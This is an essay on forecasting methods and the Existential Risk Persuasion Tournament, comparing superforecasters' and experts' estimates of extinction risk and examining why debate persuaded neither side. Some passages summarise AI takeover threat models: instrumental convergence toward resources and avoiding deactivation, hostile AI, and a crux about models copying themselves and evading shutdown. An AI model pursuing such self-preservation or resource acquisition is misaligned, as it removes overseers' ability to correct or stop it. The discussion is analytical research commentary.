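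*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes centralisation as the key property of a network for crowd wisdom. But *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq and colleagues, 2020), a reanalysis of four experiments with 4,002 participants, found that the effect of social influence depends not only on network structure but also on the kind of estimate, including how people's first answers are distributed. A dominant voice is therefore risky but not always harmful. If most people guess far too low, for example, an influential person who guesses high can pull the group toward the truth. In the coin example, putting the person who said 95 at the centre would have lowered the average to 117.5.

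Groups with a political bias can improve too. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) had Democrats and Republicans answer politically charged factual questions in separate networks. After seeing answers from their own side, both parties became more accurate, and their average answers moved closer together. However, the questions had definite answers, and some participants presumably knew roughly what they were.

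### Small debates and the Delphi method

Keeping discussion groups separate is one way to get the benefits of discussion without making everyone's errors alike. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas and his co-authors asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions for a minute each and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 original estimates.

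The combined answers of twenty people who had talked in groups were more accurate than those of thousands who had not. People influenced only members of their own group, so the groups' remaining errors could still cancel out. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions where it is easy to judge whether the group is right and nobody has a reason to vote strategically.

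The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is also designed to limit the influence of dominant people. Experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and then revise over several rounds. A coordinator usually takes the median of the final answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) compared the published experiments. Delphi did better than a simple average of independent estimates in twelve studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about equally well in two.

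This is encouraging, but a count of studies doesn't show how large the improvements were, and many of the experiments used students answering almanac questions instead of experts making forecasts. One explanation for Delphi's success, as in the coin example, is that people who know more hold firm while the others move toward them. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only the group's median, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. So someone who doesn't change their forecast after hearing the other side's reasons may have considered them properly.

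### Human and AI forecasts

Language models can also use human forecasts as advice. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) compared twelve models with 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, and found no detectable difference in accuracy between the models' combined forecasts and the human crowd's. In a second experiment, two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, forecast again after seeing the human median. They became 17% to 28% more accurate but, like Yaniv's students, would have gained more by simply averaging their first forecasts with the advice.

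In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), another team led by Schoenegger had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. People who used a more advanced assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with an older model that gave no forecasts. The researchers had told one advanced assistant to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and both improved accuracy. The conversations may have helped by making people think more carefully, whatever the quality of the advice. The experiment had only six questions, one of which gave very unusual results, so it provides little evidence about when such help works.

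The models in both experiments are long out of date, so the results are better evidence about how advice works than about how well current AI forecasts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more recent but studies judging debates, not forecasting events. Its judges worked in groups of three or four people, or in mixed groups of people and AI models. Debate helped the people correct their mistakes, but the weaker models did not benefit in the same way. If this result carries over to forecasting, how much an exchange of arguments helps depends on the ability of the people or models listening to it.

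### What extinction questions lack

Averaging works best when people's errors are independent. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the error variance of an average of n equally accurate people, as a fraction of one person's, is

r + (1 − r) ÷ n

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts has 55% of the error variance of a single forecast, and the average of a thousand has just over 50%. No number of such forecasts can beat the average of two independent ones, which has 50%. People are also bad at noticing how little correlated forecasts add. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue conflicting independent opinions and put some trust in agreement among opinions that are not independent.

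Forecasters of extinction read many of the same reports and start from the same few base rates, so their errors are probably far from independent. Nobody can measure the correlation, because that would require knowing the forecasters' errors on many similar questions.

Skill is only partly identifiable here, because neither the superforecasters' short-term records nor the experts' knowledge shows who is better at estimating the chance of extinction. By the earlier calculation, unless the two groups' errors overlap, siding with one group makes sense only if your chance of picking the better one is well above 75%. That is some reason to give both groups weight, but the calculation assumes that neither group has a consistent bias, and it doesn't cover how to average very small probabilities.

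Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project saw their Brier scores and could learn whom to trust. Forecasters get no such feedback on extinction by 2100, and even frequent feedback doesn't always help. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, American football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season on whether the favourite would win by more than a stated number of points. The researchers set these margins so that favourites were a bad bet. The fans still bet on favourites too often, even when they knew this, and the bias grew as the season went on. They seem to have interpreted their wins and losses in ways that confirmed their intuitions.

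Those fans shared a bias, which neither a larger crowd nor averaging could remove. Yet when the researchers asked for the expected difference in points instead of a bet, the crowd's predictions were unbiased. Estimates of extinction risk also depend heavily on how the question is asked. For example, the public's estimates changed greatly when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. The football researchers could check both kinds of prediction against the final scores, but we have no outcomes to show which way of asking about extinction gives more accurate answers.

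## What happened when superforecasters and experts debated extinction for four months?

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run the XPT. COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics, and some people claimed to have predicted it, but the two could find no systematic survey of what experts expected from such risks. Ord's well-known estimates covered several fields but came from one person. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were meant to converge on good estimates by working together. Over four months, 169 people wrote more than five million words of explanation and argument, but most finished with roughly the same forecasts they had started with.

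### The participants

The institute invited people at university laboratories, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. The institute accepted more experts on AI than on climate because it had more questions about AI, and ended up with only about ten nuclear war specialists. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was a convenience sample, meaning that the institute took qualified people who were willing to take part rather than drawing names at random from a known list.

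The institute's posts are inconsistent about whether 80 or 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The number is almost certainly 89, with 80 experts. 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction, and the dropout rates, 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, also support this count. The published paper lists 72 superforecasters and 39 experts among the 111 people who finished, according to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the paper's two versions. Those numbers match the dropout rates only if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts began.

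### Stages and prizes

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to forecast the chance of catastrophe and extinction from each main cause by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The tournament then went through four stages.

1. People forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
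2. They joined a team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The institute merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and they argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise one last time.

Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage. They also debated in writing, on an online platform, and unlike in a Delphi study, they were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

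The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasion. It set funds aside to pay the most accurate short-run forecasters in 2024 and 2030, as measured by a proper scoring rule. For persuasion, team members voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners got cash. A prize for accuracy about 2100 would have motivated hardly anyone, because it would not have been paid for 78 years.

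### Reciprocal scoring

For questions about the distant future, the institute paid people to predict other forecasters' answers instead of the event. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote shortly before the tournament, argues that ordinary forecasting contests work badly for extinction because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. It proposes supplementing them with tests of how well people predict each other's judgments. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had already developed a method for this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021).

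1. Recruit forecasters with strong track records.
2. Divide them into two groups that cannot see each other's forecasts.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
4. Pay each person according to the squared distance between her prediction and that median, with more money for a smaller distance.

One worry is that everyone will settle on a lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their numbers match. The lazy answer is zero, a quick web search gives 100 million, and days of careful modelling give 500 million. If all three say zero, they all win, so none of them has any reason to do more. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they can match her only by doing it too, and all three say 500 million.

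The argument also assumes, as Karger and colleagues state, that each forecaster expects careful work to lead the others to the same answer. In the XPT, careful work did not produce that agreement. A superforecaster who thought the risk from AI was 0.4% and wanted the prize for predicting the experts' forecasts had to write down what she thought the experts believed, even if she was sure they were wrong.

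Private information causes a similar problem. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language should leave it out of her prediction if she expects the other group to have missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That figure is optimistic because colleagues tend to read and miss the same things.

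Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, randomly assigned to three groups of about 500. One group simply gave forecasts, another earned money for being right, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid one, so reciprocal scoring seems to make people try about as hard as paying them for accuracy does. But superforecasters are known to be good at short-run questions like the ones in this test, so anyone who matched them was probably close to the truth too, and nobody knows whether that holds for extinction.

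In the XPT, participants gave three answers to each distant question: their own belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. Only the two predictions earned money. The published medians, including the 0.38% and the 3%, mostly summarize participants' own beliefs, so the prizes did not directly reward anyone for getting the tournament's best-known numbers right.

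### The forecasts for 2100

For AI and nuclear war, the experts in this table are the specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
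| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found this surprising because Ord had estimated that engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

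The superforecasters' median estimates for separate causes of extinction (AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural disasters) add up to about 0.47%, less than half their median of 1% for extinction from any cause. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the medians for each cause don't have to add up to the median for the total. If three people each put 1% on a different cause and nothing on the others, the median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 1%.

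Before the tournament, Karger thought the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were less used to small probabilities. The last row of the table is evidence against that, because the two groups gave virtually the same answer for asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes. A 0.004% risk over 78 years is about 1 in 2 million a year, well within the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long humans have survived. The groups also gave similar answers to other questions with a long historical record, including some about the climate and health emergencies, but disagreed where there was no such record.

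Whether superforecasters and experts were close on nuclear war depends on how you measure the gap. The institute describes nuclear war as the risk on which the groups were most similar, which is fair in percentage points, since their extinction forecasts differed by about half a point for nuclear war and 2.6 points for AI. But the ratio between their forecasts was almost as large for nuclear war as for AI. Percentage points are better for judging whether a risk is below some limit, such as 1%, while the ratio matters more when multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake. Clancy did this kind of calculation to find out whether the benefits of scientific research exceed its dangers, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

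On AI, the two groups agreed more about the technology than about its consequences. The median expert expected advanced AI, which the institute defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. They expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

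### How far the medians moved

AI extinction is one of the few questions on which the groups' forecasts moved noticeably closer. In the first stage, before anyone had talked, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to about 8. The narrowing came entirely from the experts, as the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them. The groups also converged somewhat on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes.

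Karger gives little weight to the change in the AI figures. It is statistically significant if every forecast counts as independent, but the forecasts were not independent, because the participants had spent months reading each other's comments. The experts may also have been reacting to the news, because AI safety was getting more attention that year. He concludes that persuasion was "largely a wash" overall. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners.

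Dropouts make the movement harder to interpret, because a median can fall without anyone changing their mind. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 2%. The paper keeps dropouts' forecasts in the relevant analyses, which reduces this problem. Karger accepts that the high dropout rate was a serious weakness for measuring changes of mind, and that the experts might have moved more if they had all stayed. He is less concerned about the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, and he thinks those who left wouldn't have either.

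### Correlated worries

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Rodriguez asked Karger whether the results might reflect people's general optimism or pessimism. Karger replied that the pattern was one of his favourite findings and not necessarily a flaw. Some people may have thought that civilisation is fragile, which would make every threat more dangerous. Others may have expected AI to make both pathogens and nuclear war more likely, which would raise all three estimates. He conceded that the data can't distinguish these explanations from general optimism or pessimism.

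The differences might also come from habit. Of two people who both think a disaster is very unlikely, one might write 1% and the other 0.01% for every such risk. Their estimates would then be correlated across topics even if they had identical views about all of them.

### Who predicted the others best

The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth gave a median estimate of about 0.09% for extinction caused by AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among the experts, the best fifth often gave estimates around ten times lower than their colleagues'.

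If skill at predicting other people is linked to skill at predicting events, this result favours the lower estimates. There is some evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but none for questions about 2100. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which required little special insight. Someone whose own estimate is 0.4%, and who assumes that people like her roughly agree, will guess the superforecasters' median almost exactly. An expert with unusually low estimates has the same advantage in guessing that median. Part of the link between low estimates and predicting others well would therefore appear even if the low estimates were wrong.

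Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This counts against them more because they had months to learn what the others thought and had money at stake. But they could misjudge their colleagues' opinions and still be right about AI. Forecasting accuracy hasn't settled the matter so far either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions that have resolved and beliefs about existential risk.

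### Doubts about the sample

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to treat extinction, and AI in particular, as an urgent problem. Experts with fewer ties to the movement might well have given lower figures. The institute warns that its experts do not represent their fields, and Karger adds that they were probably younger than most people would imagine. One reader suggested that the experts who signed up may also have been unusually open to strange ideas. Superforecasters already forecast in their spare time, but spending four months on it is an odd thing for an expert to do.

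Karger pointed out that selection could also work in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong and they wouldn't enjoy taking part. If many others felt the same, a fuller sample of superforecasters would have been even less worried, and the true gap could be wider than the one the XPT found.

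He is somewhat reassured that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys. That is a weak defence, because people who worry about AI are probably also more likely to answer a survey about it. He would rather have started with a defined list of authors in the field, as Katja Grace did in her surveys of AI researchers, so that readers would at least know which larger group the answers came from.

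### Complaints about effort

Several participants were unimpressed by the debate. One remembered teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. Another said that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion, and he believed the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster. Others mainly blamed the format. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and replies to his comments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and he never felt he knew any of them.

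These recollections come from a few people and may not be typical. Karger, who read the exchanges during the tournament, agrees that their quality varied a great deal. Some were excellent, and others reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one, an expert based his forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the forecast changed.

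He replies that critics could say of any study that the participants should have tried harder, and that no earlier study of these risks had got as much work out of experts and superforecasters. Both points are true, but they don't show whether the participants considered the arguments properly. He has also said he would ask fewer questions, because people had to divide their attention among too many, and give the debates more structure. For its next study, on nuclear risk, the institute surveyed 100 experts instead of asking them to stay for four months.

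### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released two reviews of the XPT report in summer 2024: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, the criticisms included a lack of training for participants, unsuitable ways of combining the forecasts, and confidence intervals that didn't capture the real uncertainty.

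The confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk shows only how much that median might have changed with a different sample of superforecasters. The interval is narrow for an unprecedented event, with an upper end only about twice the lower end, but it leaves out each person's own uncertainty and the possibility that all of them are wrong in the same direction. A narrow interval also doesn't mean that the superforecasters agreed with each other. In the first stage, their estimates of AI extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%, while the final median was 0.0001%.

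The Unjournal also asked whether showing participants earlier forecasts had influenced their answers. The background material on AI risk listed seven previous estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the AI experts' first median was 6%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the limit of respectable pessimism. That may well have happened, though many of the experts would presumably have had these estimates in mind without being shown them.

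The organisers did not reply to the reviews in writing. In their 2025 paper, they provide the data and code, compare the tournament with the Delphi method, and admit that giving up anonymity after the first stage may have been a mistake. They do not add the statistical tests the reviewers wanted. The paper was probably already with the journal when the reviews appeared, so the changes may not have been a response to them.

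### The survey of the public

The most serious doubt about the numbers comes from the institute's own survey of several hundred members of the public, recruited through the website Prolific. Their median estimates were initially 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts', and Karger at first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the specialists.

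The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them the real probabilities of eight to ten unlikely events and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000, and new knowledge about extinction is unlikely to explain the drop.

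Karger thinks people rarely deal with probabilities below 1%, so they say "2%" when they mean "very unlikely". He mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of human extinction at about 15%. Comparisons with known risks may correct this habit. When Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

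But the comparisons can mislead people too. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up survey, it found that several people were simply choosing the lowest number available. They may have meant only that extinction is extremely unlikely. If so, 1 in 15 million is no more a considered estimate than 5% was.

The institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts when Karger discussed it in 2024. Their answers would probably change less than the public's, but even a change a thousand times smaller would cut the experts' 3% to a tiny fraction of 1%. The tournament is therefore better evidence that the groups disagree than of how high the risk is, since both answered the same questions in the same format. The format can't explain everything, though, because both groups gave 0.004% for natural extinction, which shows that the experts could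 use a much smaller number than the 3% they gave for AI.

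## Why did neither side persuade the other?

Perhaps the participants in the XPT never argued about AI properly. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (McCluskey, 2023) gives some support for this. McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster whose account influenced Scott Alexander, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with.

### Attention and hype

The organisers asked everyone to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have argued about a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger dispute. He suggested asking when AI would become dangerous if nobody had made sure it shared human aims, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought the discussion produced little after the first couple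 of weeks.

The superforecasters who dismissed recent AI progress as hype remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey can see why someone who follows AI through headlines would think AI had been thirty years away for seventy-five years. He admits he had nearly forgotten that intelligent people held this view, and he was not ready to argue against it. He made progress with the superforecaster who was puzzled about AI and causality, by pointing him to Judea Pearl's work, but suspects the man had other objections he never got round to describing.

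Debate did change some minds. An expert who replied to McCluskey recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they hadn't considered and clearing up misreadings of the questions. McCluskey himself raised his estimate of extinction from natural causes from 0.01% to 2% after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count. The experts cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million. So people could change their forecasts substantially in this format, and poor attention can't fully explain why they didn't do so on AI extinction.

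The tournament's early timing does not fully explain why neither side persuaded the other either. It ended just before the release of ChatGPT, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and that most of them kept their estimates.

### Anchors and long chains of steps

The list of earlier estimates in the background material may have pulled the experts' answers toward 5%, but the superforecasters received the same list. Anchoring could therefore explain the gap only if the experts were more suggestible. One reader proposed that they were, but nobody has tested it.

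The list may also have had a subtler influence. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had put their own numbers into the structure of Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps leading to disaster. He suspected that this method tends to produce answers near 5%, because people struggle to imagine each step and give it a probability not far from 50%.

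The same arithmetic can produce both groups' medians. Suppose the path to extinction has six steps. Someone who gives each step a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. Someone who gives each step 56% gets about 3%. A modest difference at every step thus becomes roughly an eightfold difference in the total. If an argument persuades the first person to raise one step to 56%, her total rises only from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

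In the teams' written summaries, the arguments concerned different steps. Sceptics doubted that existing methods would lead to sufficiently capable AI, expected governments to fight back, and thought it would be extremely hard to reduce humanity to 5,000 people. They pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and argued that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. One team compared people in remote places to raccoons, which a hostile AI would also have no reason to exterminate. More worried participants replied that AI might help create a new pathogen, that people would give AI control of important systems because it was efficient, and that there might be only a few chances to get the AI's goals right. An expert could win any one of these arguments without changing a superforecaster's forecast very much.

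### Estimates that assume AGI arrives

If the groups had disagreed only about when AI would match human abilities, they should have agreed once they assumed the same date. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world just as profoundly.

| Median estimate of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
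|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The first row differs from the tournament's main results because it includes only the 78 superforecasters and 21 experts who answered the survey. Two more experts answered the questions about AGI. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 reduces the ratio from about nine to six, so timelines explain some of the disagreement but leave most of it unexplained. The gap, however, grows from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. The tournament's full report, quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, also concludes that the superforecasters were not mainly expecting AI progress to stall. The two groups gave similar forecasts for three tests of AI ability in 2030.

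McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement concerned how powerful AI would become this century. That could still be right, because people who agree on the date of AGI may disagree about how far AI will surpass human ability afterward.

The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile. Anyone who estimates a 1% chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, and a 0.225% chance overall, can give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. Yet the median superforecaster in the tournament expected advanced AI by 2060. The definitions differed and the medians may come from different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But some superforecasters may never have connected their forecasts of AI progress with those of extinction. If they had given AGI by 2070 an even chance, their 1% estimate would have implied an overall risk of at least 0.5%.

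### Looking for confirmation

In their journal paper, Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation. People with limited time and patience tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They are more careful when a wrong forecast could soon embarrass them, but a forecast for 2100 won't do that in the near future. As evidence, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. It also cites the finding that they overestimated how worried other people were.

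Both findings fit this account, but they also fit others. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 will give unusual answers about 2100 and ordinary ones about 2024, however carefully she has looked for evidence against her view. She may overestimate other people's worry simply because most of her colleagues are worried. Both findings also concern the worried side, but the superforecasters moved less. If a long wait for feedback makes people careless, it should affect someone who puts the risk at 0.4% just as much.

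Careful reasoners could also have kept disagreeing because they started from different base rates or interpreted the evidence differently. A better test would be to ask similar people the same long-range questions and tell only some of them that related results were coming soon. Confirmation is a plausible explanation for both groups, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it mattered more than honest differences in starting point.

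The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions, so those results would have given neither group much reason to defer to the other.

### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and only on AI risk. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents commit to describing each other's views fairly and agreeing in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks.

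The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all came from the XPT, where they had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for the concerned group.

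They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
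| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, not because of anything a sceptic had told them. One did cite a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

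The sceptics were people whose estimates were still below 1% after four months of the XPT, so the selection had already excluded anyone the experts had persuaded. The result is good evidence that more debate has little effect on committed sceptics, but weaker evidence about superforecasters in general.

### Whether they understood each other

Readers of the XPT results had suggested that the two sides agreed so little because they did not understand each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked everyone to list the best arguments for both sides, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about the pace of progress, the difficulty of controlling AI systems, and the pressure on companies to hurry. They also knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources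 and avoiding deactivation. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and distrusted theories with little evidence.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If six steps each have a 60% chance, the chance of all six happening is less than 5%, whether they lead to extinction or survival. Whichever outcome seems to require many steps will therefore look unlikely, and the two groups disagreed about which outcome that was. Someone could repeat the other group's individual points correctly and still miss this disagreement.

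Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he rejects poor engagement as an explanation, and that he sees no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, but the sceptics' median moved so little in 80 hours that he is probably right. Adversarial collaborations in other fields also often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

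### How to measure a crux

The groups might have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. In that case, they should have been able to name events before 2030 that would bring their views closer. They and the organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and the institute chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each. Participants spent about an hour each on four more detailed questions.

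For each event, participants gave its probability and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happened. The institute then calculated what they should think if it didn't happen:

risk if it doesn't happen = (current risk − chance of the event × risk if it happens) ÷ (1 − chance of the event)

Suppose a sceptic's current estimate is 0.1%. She gives some alarming discovery about AI a 1% chance and says it would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1%. If the discovery isn't made, which she considers 99% likely, her estimate should fall only slightly, to (0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99, or about 0.091%.

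*Value of information* measures how much a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

p × log(1 ÷ p) + (1 − p) × log(1 ÷ (1 − p))

Uncertainty is highest when the estimated probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. The value of a crux is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after learning the answer. To compare people with different starting estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues divide this by the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. The sceptic's crux has about 1.8% of that value, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the discovery occurs.

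Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect her estimate to change much. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would later reach 1%, her estimate today should already be above 0.1%. The small changes the sceptics expected therefore result partly from their low estimates and don't show that the sceptics are closed-minded.

### What the cruxes showed

The worked example uses the sceptics' median answers about METR, which evaluates AI systems. The question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. The table gives each group's median answers for this and four other events, all with a 2030 deadline. "Risk" means the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

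| Event | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
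| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't always fit the formula above. With only eleven people in each group, small differences between cruxes could be due to chance.

A second measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much the answer to a question should narrow the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The METR question was one of the best by this measure, and its median pair was two participants they call Blake and Yael.

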